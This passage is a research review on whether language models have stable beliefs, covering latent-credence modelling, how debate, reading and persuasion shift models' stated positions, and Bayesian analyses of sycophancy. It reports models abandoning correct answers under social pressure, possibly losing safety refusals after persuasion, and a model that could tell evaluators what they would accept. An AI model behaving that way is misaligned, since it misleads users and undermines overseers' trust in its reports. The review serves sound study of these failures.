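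Someone with credence z in the disease expects to gain 4z − (1 − z) points from the bet, which is positive when z is above 20%. Weighing the two kinds of error gives the same cut-off. A consistent believer who cares only about the expected result should therefore switch from "no" to "yes" at 20% under all three wordings of the prompt.

Each prompt stood alone and repeated the details of the case, so the model couldn't draw on its earlier answers. Any consistency had to come from the weights and the shared description. If the model's answers are consistent across 16 separate queries, it can have a stable position even though, as the sceptic complains, it retains nothing between them.

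Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For yes-or-no decisions they used this formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

"Logit" is another name for log-odds, and a = 1 means the model decides "yes". The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. β must be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. When asked for a probability, the model may give answers that vary at random, but their average must equal z, which ties z to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

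The model is equally likely to decide either way when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when logit(z) = −α/β. Suppose, with invented values, that α = 1.7 and β = 2 for the prompt with the 20% rule. Then −α/β = −0.85, which is the log-odds of a 30% probability. The model is more likely to decide "yes" than "no" only when its degree of belief is above 30%, although the prompt told it to act at 20%. It decides "yes" about 26% of the time at z = 20% and about 71% of the time at z = 40%. If α were 8.5 and β were 10, the threshold would still be 30%, but the model's decisions would change much more sharply around it, with "yes" about 0.5% of the time at z = 20% and 99% at z = 40%.

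### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

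For the most capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60 to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly rose with general capability. The stronger models also behaved more like the decisive model in the example, switching from "no" to "yes" over a narrow range of z.

Smolin and Wilder checked whether their formula was too simple by trying two hidden numbers per case and, separately, a more flexible curve in place of the straight line in log-odds. Neither change improved the predictions detectably, which is good evidence that a single hidden number per case captures most of what is systematic in the answers.

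The harder test was to predict answers to kinds of question that the fit had never included. For this they built the instructed threshold τ into the formula and used the same α and β for every wording:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β [ logit(z) − logit(τ) ]

They fitted this formula to two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third, for example predicting bets from a fit to only probability rules and error costs. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then held back a wording and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly, and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models got much worse. This result counts for more than the original fit because a curve fitted to past answers about kidney disease has no particular reason to work for bets on a survey experiment, whereas a formula that combines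 a degree of belief with an instruction does.

The fitted thresholds show where the weaker models went wrong. They often needed a higher z to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent rule about probabilities, as if the word "bet" made them cautious. Many people show the same caution, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it is irrational. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Even the weaker models' decisions varied systematically with z, so Smolin and Wilder still find it useful to attribute degrees of belief to them, though these may not be probabilities that the models then apply to a rule.

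They also tested a shortcut that matters to ordinary users, which is to ask the model for a probability. For the best models, this alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. So a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions, at least in these tasks, where there was no obvious incentive for misleading answers.

That condition is important. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. Their example is an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurements of sunshine. One system might report its best guess about everything, while another gives whatever answer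 the evaluators would judge true. If both do equally well wherever the developers can check, feedback can't distinguish them, even though their answers about sunshine may differ. A system that consistently imitated its evaluators could also score well on Smolin and Wilder's test, and z would then measure its estimate of what evaluators would accept.

### What the predictions leave open

An interpretationist can take these results as direct support for attributing beliefs to the strongest models. The other accounts require more than these results. An ordinary medical risk calculator that worked out one probability from a patient's profile and used it to answer all 16 questions would do very well on the kidney cases. Few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill, and Hofweber and colleagues could ask whether anything in it has truth as its standard. A language model does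 the same across medicine, party games and social science, without anyone programming the link between its probabilities and its bets. That makes the comparison with a calculator less apt, but success on more tasks will not persuade a critic who thinks belief requires a certain kind of inner state.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that these are evidence of belief. They don't claim to have found a representation inside the model, and they caution that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence quite differently from people. They also tested only single decisions about a binary unknown, whereas the question of whether tariffs are good policy depends partly on values. Nobody argued with the models in the main experiment, so although z varied between patients, the experiment doesn't show how it would change if a user insisted, over many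 messages, that a particular patient was ill.

### Who holds the belief

If "belief" is a useful description, we still need to ask what holds the beliefs. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers considers the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread across machines, and the thread, meaning the sequence of steps that makes up one conversation. He favours virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. The paper treats the question of physical location as reasonable but fruitless.

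Dynomight's screenshots showed the same model contradicting what it had told the acquaintance about tariffs. If the model is the believer, it held inconsistent views or none. If each thread is a separate believer, the two threads disagreed, and the acquaintance might have changed what one of them believed, though the change would not have reached other users.

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a probability. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Within each case, the model's weights and the facts stayed the same, and only the reasoning varied, by chance.

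About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. For example, if the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after the same piece also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share due to the reasoning is 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5. Two instances of one model, given identical information, can therefore reach different views by reasoning differently, so their beliefs don't belong entirely to the weights.

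Smolin and Wilder also collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They estimated z from some of the outputs and predicted the rest, using evidence either from the same piece of reasoning or from a different one. Evidence from a different piece still predicted fairly well, because instances of one model tend to share views, but evidence from the same piece generally did better, sometimes by a lot. A sensible description is that the weights give every instance similar starting beliefs, which the text in each instance's context then shifts in different directions. Ben works similarly, with a fixed starting credence and a diary, but his diary contained evidence, while the models' beliefs changed in response to reasoning they had written themselves, with no new facts in it.

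Even a single conversation may be too large a unit to attribute beliefs to. A user can ask a chatbot to speak as a committed protectionist for ten minutes and then to drop the part, and its stated beliefs will change within the same conversation. Shanahan describes this as role play. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* calls the underlying model a simulator and the characters it can produce simulacra, several of which remain possible until the text narrows them down. Beliefs, if there are any, would then belong to the character. Shanahan can imagine enhancements, such as a longer lifetime and a lasting memory, that might justify talking about a system's needs, desires and selfhood, and so narrow the gap between role-playing these things and actually having them.

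Some philosophers think the character is only a projection by the user. Jonathan Birch defends this view by arguing that several models may contribute to a single conversation, so no one continuous mind is behind the character. Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character and its mind can be real patterns in the conversation. In their view, the number of machines or models that produced the text matters less than whether the character's attitudes are coherent throughout it.

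A researcher could give the protectionist the same kind of test as the kidney patients. They would ask for the 16 outputs while the model was in character, ask again after it dropped the role, and check whether one z predicted both sets. Smolin and Wilder propose comparing candidate believers in roughly this way, by measuring how far their beliefs agree, but their experiment compared only pieces of reasoning and did not vary the character.

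## How far conversation and reading shift a model's stated positions

Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model takes a fairly consistent position on a case when nobody argues with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues studied what happens to a model's positions after a long discussion or a lot of reading. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two open models. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

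### Asking before and after

Geng and colleagues asked a model for its position with an empty context, gave it a task, and asked again with the task still in the context. In the notation used earlier, they compared p(y | x, ∅) with p(y | x, c) and counted a shift when the answer y changed. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, mistakenly describes Grok 4 as being trained on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The model only had the text in its context.

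Two of the four tasks directly addressed the position at issue. In the debate task, the model discussed a case for ten rounds with another model that started from the opposite view. In the persuasion task, the other model had to use a particular technique, such as supplying facts, evoking empathy or citing people of high status. The tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that a model may have reason to refuse), each run with three random seeds. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform in a public square before the city has processed their permits for loudspeakers and projections.

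The other two tasks resembled ordinary work. In the reading task, the model summarised one of 14 political texts, half conservative and half progressive. In the research task, it got only a title and had to find material on the web. Before and after each task, it took a side on 51 political questions, from gun control to student debt, with instructions not to hedge.

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour. For the political questions, they gave the model software tools and a task. In one scenario, it staffs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny entry for a French business traveller who has no documents. A second model then judged which political position the decision implied, and counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. That reading is debatable, because an officer who favours open borders might still follow the rules. For the dilemmas, they asked the model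 what it would do in a given role, such as the city official in charge, and a judge model classified the reply.

| Task | Model | Share of stated positions that changed | Share of actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Reading | GPT-5 | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| Reading | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 27.9% |
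| Reading | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 32.5% |

Persuasion moved GPT-5 even further than debate did. Factual arguments changed 72.7% of its stated positions, and appeals to empathy changed 65.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved much less, partly because it often refused the safety queries. Its refusals tended to lead the other model to agree with it.

The reading figures are averages over the 14 texts. For Grok 4, 27.2% is about 14 of the 51 answers, but Machiavelli's *The Prince* changed only 8 and Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* changed 26. Conservative texts generally had more effect. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on only 21.6% of the questions, so a conservative book had more answers to change. Research had less effect than reading, changing 1.7% of GPT-5's stated positions, or less than one answer per text, and about a tenth of the other three commercial models' positions. Geng and colleagues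 note that research agents often take only short excerpts from web pages because of copyright restrictions.

The researchers also tried to find out which parts of a text caused the shifts. Across ten topics and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions. The figure stayed at 90% when they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, so they conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its positions when given only the 50 closest sentences, so either the framing or the specific information seems to be enough for this model.

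### How often answers change anyway

To interpret these percentages, we need to know how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, which Geng and colleagues don't report. Two fresh answers from the invented model that says "yes" 30% of the time would differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. That is close to the roughly 40% of actions that changed after debate for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of persuasion technique also made no significant difference to actions. An unstable measure of behaviour would produce much the same pattern even if the debate had no effect.

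Random variation can't easily explain the shifts in stated positions. Two independent answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time, and that often only if the model has no leaning, so GPT-5's 54.7% almost certainly reflects the debate. For the political questions, the research task provides a rough control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, which suggests that its answers are steady and that reading caused most of the 10.4% shift. Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its answers after research, so by the same reasoning, reading accounts for at least 16 of its 27 percentage points.

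AIhub cites a statistical test with p < 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are systematic. According to the paper, the test checks whether the average share of changed answers is above zero. A share can't fall below zero, so a model whose answers only varied at random could also pass.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, included a condition without persuasion, though they used small, older models. They asked GPT-4.1-nano for its stance on 56 controversial claims, asked again, and then asked a third time after eight unrelated questions. Without persuasion, the model changed its stance the second time in 80% of trials, and the change lasted in 52% of trials. With persuasion, lasting changes rose to between 63% and 69%, depending on the tactic, so most of what looked like successful persuasion would have happened anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, persuasion made lasting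 changes less common. Random answers could produce changes in only half of trials, well below GPT-4.1-nano's 80%, so asking again may itself have acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

The best control comes from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, who tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 240 short moral stories and had each model judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They then replayed the same conversation many times with one added line of pushback and many times without it:

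Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( rᵢ,line − rᵢ,control )

Here rᵢ,line is how often the model abandons its answer to story i after the line of pushback, rᵢ,control is how often it does so when the researchers delete that line, and N is the number of stories. The subtraction matters because a model can change its answers without any pushback. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers this way. If 40% had changed after pushback, the pushback would have accounted for 14 percentage points.

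When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, without giving an argument, GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 points, Sonnet 5 by 25.5 and Opus 5 not at all. In one story, the narrator cleans an open wound with water. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its first answers and again in the control, but changed its verdict to "wrong" when given only the user's opinion.

A model that changes its answer when a user states an opinion may not change it when the user only disputes the answer. When the user mildly disputed the answer without proposing another, Sonnet 5 moved by only 4.0 points, while Haiku 4.5 moved by 21.7, compared with 13.1 when the user stated an opinion. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a single score for how easily a model changes its answers is misleading.

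### Statements and actions

In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds and then settled, while behaviour went on changing. One possible explanation is that the same influence acts on both, but behaviour starts further from the point where the answer flips. Suppose the log-odds that the model will side with its opponent start at −0.5 for its statement and −2 for its action, and each round adds 0.4 to both. After two rounds, the statement is at +0.3 (a 57% probability) and the action is at −1.2 (23%). The action doesn't pass 50% until the sixth round.

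This might explain why GPT-5's statements changed more than its actions, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. The behaviour measure could be unstable, or the conversation could affect a model's actions in ways that don't show up when it is asked directly about its position. The paper's abstract describes the two kinds of change as aligned, but its conclusion describes them as diverging, which fits the figures better. For example, after research on Marx's *Capital*, GPT-5 changed 2 of its 51 answers but 6 of its 39 actions.

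Jeong and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to persuade a model about one subject and then gave it unrelated work. After these attempts, GPT-4.1-nano spent 56% longer on a web research task than after a neutral conversation, but only 15% longer than with no added conversation. The effect was broadly similar whether or not the model had changed its stance, and its behaviour did not reliably change more in the setups where it was easiest to persuade. In these experiments, the earlier conversation seems to have affected the model's work largely regardless of its stated position.

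When a user argues a chatbot out of its stated position, the change is weak evidence of what it will do next if it can also book travel or approve invoices. Its behaviour may also change even if its stated position doesn't. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities predict decisions, but they used fresh queries, so the finding may not hold after a long argument.

### Political positions in newer tests

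Other researchers have measured political drift in different ways, and their results seem to conflict. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) sampled 300 five-turn conversations across ten models. The model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through four stages of role play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). No model's score moved by more than 8.5 points.

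The two results are compatible. In the conversations, the most common change was from neutral to agreement, and 26.6% began with a neutral reply or a refusal and ended with the model agreeing. A model that first sets out both sides and then picks one when pressed has become less cautious, but it hasn't reversed its position. *PoliticsBench* averages over 20 scenarios, so movements to the left and right can cancel out. It is good evidence that role play doesn't push a model's politics steadily in one direction, but it provides little evidence of how stable any single answer is.

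Wording can change a model's stated position even without a conversation. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers replaced the terms in a political question with ones the other side prefers, without changing its substance. This reversed the stated position of commercial models in 4.2% of cases overall. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of cases, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Recent models evidently differ a great deal, so the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures are a poor guide to any particular current model.

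### Whether a shift is a fault

Geng and colleagues had models write the dilemmas and told them to avoid any with an obviously correct answer. A person who changed sides on the dilemma about street artists after ten rounds of discussion wouldn't have done anything wrong, and we might think worse of someone who couldn't be persuaded.

Forcing the model to choose a side also makes small changes look large. If its chance of favouring the artists falls from 51% to 49%, its most likely answer flips even though its view has hardly changed. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's first answers had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's first answers were most divided, the effect was 91.7 points. But models also gave way on stories where their first answers had been unanimous.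 Because there were far more of these stories, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

Grok 4's response to the progressive texts may be another example. About 20% of its forced choices changed, but when it rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, none of the seven texts moved its average rating by much more than a point. Either the changes cancelled out or many of the choices had been close to begin with.

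Safety queries are different because a model that first refuses and later helps may have lost a safeguard, or it may have correctly identified the request as harmless. The 54.7% for GPT-5 combines dilemmas and safety queries, so it can't be used as a failure rate. Geng asks in AIhub which beliefs should stay fixed and which should change. The answer depends partly on whether the arguments were good, which a count of changed answers doesn't measure.

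### Commitments that ought to hold

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) defines a core belief by how much else depends on it. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to give up counting and measurement too, whereas someone who learns that a friend has moved house can keep all their other beliefs. A core belief should therefore survive almost any conversation, even one that raises an argument its holder can't answer.

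Sokol and colleagues tried to persuade models of five falsehoods without offering evidence: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They used 20 tactics, including appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, using the model's earlier concessions against it, and accusing it of evasive habits of argument. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five fresh conversations with each model about each falsehood.

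Every model abandoned its stated position in at least one case. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. DeepSeek Reasoner said that it was setting aside its training data and that the Earth is flat. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 often resisted these appeals, but changed their positions in response to arguments about what a model can know or criticism of how they argued.

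This result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs, and they don't report how often that happened. A model with a 20% chance of giving way in each run has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, so a model that declined to take a position on the Earth's shape would score the same as one that called it flat. They describe the conversations as stopping at the first concession in one place and running for all 20 turns in another, which makes the number of turns hard to interpret.

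Sokol and colleagues also did not try the script on people. Someone whose friend begs them to agree, with no caveats, that the Earth is flat might say so to end the conversation. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world with stars hung like lanterns from a great dome, which reads more like fiction than a change of belief. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they accept that a model might be playing along without saying so. Other methods are needed to tell whether anything inside the model changes when it does this. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that each of these commitments gave way under at least one line of pressure they tried.

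### Persuasion towards false answers

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) gives the frequencies that the study of core beliefs lacks, though for older and mostly smaller models. The researchers used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and hate speech, and sent each of six models up to four messages, written by GPT-4o, arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the question separately and read the answer from the model's probabilities, which avoids the randomness of sampling. They left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later replies.

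The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one within four messages. With ordinary persuasion, GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7 and Llama 3.2-3B only 3.5. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3, while the 72-billion-weight version scored 32.5. The models scored lowest on medical questions, averaging 18.0.

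The researchers also tried six additional strategies, such as attributing the message to an authority or telling the model that it had low self-esteem. No strategy worked best in every case. The low self-esteem prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's robustness by an average of 19.2 points, but the appeal to authority made Mistral 7B harder to persuade. Asking models to state their confidence along with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, even though repeatedly stating an attitude can make it more stable in people.

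Like Geng and colleagues, they report no control conversation without persuasion. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but a model with 3 billion weights may be nearly guessing on some of them. Some of the smallest model's collapse may therefore reflect answers it gave with little confidence from the start.

Simple instructions made some models much better at resisting persuasion. On a smaller set of questions chosen because models had failed them, GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1 to 95.0 when the system prompt told it to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments, and to 98.6 after further training on examples of resisting persuasion. The same training barely helped Llama 3.3-70B, which went from 13.1 to 13.7. But every message in these experiments argued for a false answer, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect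 score. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-4o-mini got better at recognising bad arguments or just became less likely to change its answers, whatever the argument.

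## Whether models change answers because of evidence or pressure

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* counts any changed answer as a shift, whatever caused it. To tell whether a model had a good reason to change its answer, we need to know how much the new information should have changed it.

### How much a disagreement should count

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer to a two-way question is B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The adviser would say A 30% of the time if B were correct and 70% of the time if A were correct. Bayes' rule gives:

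P(B | adviser says A) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. (The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's.)

If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. Disagreement lowers confidence by 17 percentage points and agreement raises it by only 10, although both change the log-odds by 0.85. So a model whose confidence changes more after criticism than after support isn't necessarily biased.

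This standard judges a change by the information available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend that choice in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by arguing that credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can happen to be true. They use Bayes' rule only as an ideal, because in ordinary conversation nobody knows exactly how sure the model is or how reliable the user is. In an experiment, researchers can measure the model's confidence and specify the user's reliability.

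### Hiding the model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. In a second message, they told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The other model was invented, so the researchers could choose whether its advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was left blank.

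They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. The second prompt included the answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. A person will usually remember a recent answer even if someone covers it up, but the replacement removes Gemma's answer completely because the model has no memory of it outside the context. The weights, question and advice stay the same, so any systematic difference must come from seeing the answer.

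To measure confidence, the researchers took the scores x that Gemma gave to "a" and "b" as the next token and converted them:

confidence in a = e^(x_a/τ) / ( e^(x_a/τ) + e^(x_b/τ) )

They set τ to 3.3 because, on 40,000 other questions, that value brought confidence closest to the share of correct answers. It lowers a raw probability of 99% to a confidence of 80%.

| Advice | Answers changed, first answer hidden | Answers changed, first answer visible |
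|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12%, derived from the averages, is how often Gemma changed its answer when it received no advice. Those changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions. The visible answer adds no new information about the city, because the same weights produced it from the same question. Ben, who keeps his evidence in a diary, would make a similar mistake if he found his earlier verdict there and counted it as more evidence.

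The researchers tested some other explanations for the bias. To check whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer, they gave it an easy task (which of two numbers is even?) and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still processing the question. To check whether text in the context was outweighing knowledge in the weights, they used fictitious cities and put all the facts about them in the context too. The bias was about as large.

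The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The bias therefore depended on how the prompt labeled the answer's source, and that label can be false because a programmer can write a model's earlier turns.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The paper attributes this to the model treating the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that it was confident. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model how sure it is.

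### Too much weight on criticism

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell after disagreement by, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. After agreement, it rose by about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Both figures are relative to the correct change, so the natural difference between losing 17 points and gaining 10 can't explain the gap.

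Applying these averages to the opening example shows how the two biases interact. The model's confidence in its first answer should fall from 80% to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch answers. When the first answer was visible, models overreacted by a factor of about 2.0, after allowing for the boost from seeing that answer. Twice the correct fall is 34 points, and the boost adds back 21, which leaves confidence at 67%. This is close to the correct 63% only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

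The two effects don't cancel out in every model. GPT-4o also became more confident when it could see its first answer, but it still gave way to disagreement 83.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% when the answer was hidden.

The clearest evidence of pressure is Gemma's response to an adviser who was right only half the time. On a question with two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so the adviser's opinion should change nothing. Yet when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched to the adviser's answer if its own confidence was below 77%. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, it usually switched below 92% and 96%, whereas Bayes' rule puts the thresholds at 60% and 70%. Gemma did take reliability into account, since it switched more often for better advisers, but it also gave considerable weight to uninformative disagreement.

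Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, but they don't think sycophancy explains everything, because a model that was only deferential wouldn't hold on to an answer just because it could see it. They found both biases in Gemma 3 27B as well. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers, though the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

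### Evidence that arrives in stages

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when no adviser is involved. The researchers gave seven models some of the measurements from a patient's record, such as age or blood glucose, and obtained a probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. They also had each model estimate how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used those estimates to calculate what the second probability should have been under Bayes' rule, given the first. A model could pass with inaccurate estimates as long as they were consistent with one another.

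No model's second probability came close to the calculated one. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum average gap of 30%.) For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model now had more information.

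Some of this may be due to how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. They used raw next-token probabilities, the kind that Kumaran and colleagues had to shrink from 99% to 80%. If extra measurements push these probabilities towards 0 or 100%, errors worsen the model's score severely, even if its underlying judgment has improved. Pal and colleagues accept that poor confidence measurement could explain some of the inconsistencies they found.

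### When a user objects

A user's accuracy is rarely known, so Bayes' rule can't be used to work out how often a model should give way to them. But if the same objection is equally informative each time, the model should not give way more often when it is more confident than when it is less confident. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model that meets this condition belief-consistent.

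Pal and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to keep the answers they are more confident in. They challenged answers with messages such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. Scores ran from +1, if a model always kept more of the answers it was more confident in, to −1, if the pattern was exactly reversed. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on short factual questions, which means it tended to change its answers more often when it was more confident.

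That last result depends heavily on how one measures confidence. The −0.89 uses next-token probabilities. Measuring how often Llama repeated its answer across 100 attempts instead gave +0.64 on the same questions, so it is unclear whether Llama was more willing to give up the answers it was surest of.

Comparing right and wrong answers avoids this difficulty. On average, every model kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. GPT-4o kept 77% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% and 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lower consistency score and gave up more of its right answers, but it was much better at abandoning its wrong ones.

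The form of an objection also affects whether models change their answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with a different one from another model. About half the first answers were wrong, and in those cases the challenge was always right. The presentation of the challenge varied, and in one version the model judged both answers side by side instead of replying to a user.

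The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the chance that the first answer was wrong when the model switched, assuming half of all first answers were wrong.

| Challenge | Switched when first answer was wrong | Switched when first answer was right | Chance that a switch corrected an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
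| Full reasoning, formal wording | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% |
| Answer only, formal wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% |

A casual assertion with no reasons changed more answers than a complete argument did, and the model's agreement was then almost no evidence that its original answer had been wrong. If someone wrote "The answer should be C" and the model agreed, they could raise their estimate that it had been wrong only from 50% to 55%.

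Tone may not fully explain the difference. The formal challenges also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis before choosing. "The answer should be C" came with no such instruction. It also sounds like something a teacher with an answer key would say, so a model might reasonably take it as better evidence than a stranger's reasoning.

The models in this experiment responded partly to the content of the arguments and partly to their presentation. With formal wording, models switched more often when the challenge included reasoning than when it gave only an answer. In a sample of 319 of the full arguments, another model rated the challenge slightly better than the original reasoning when the challenged model had switched, and worse when it hadn't.

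### Whether resisting pressure makes a model stubborn

Results for newer models suggest that making models give way less often can also make them worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models factual questions, along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was correct in half the cases.

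Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far better if we only measure how often the models agree with users, but Sonnet 5 distinguished more between a user's opinion and a reliable source, with a gap of 20 percentage points against 6. A model that is very sure of its answers should rarely change them, whoever disagrees, but half of these answers were wrong, so Opus 5's resistance led it to keep some wrong answers.

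In a separate test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as before. This counts against the idea that the models were trying to please whoever was reading. It doesn't rule out training for approval as a contributing cause, because a habit of agreeing could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

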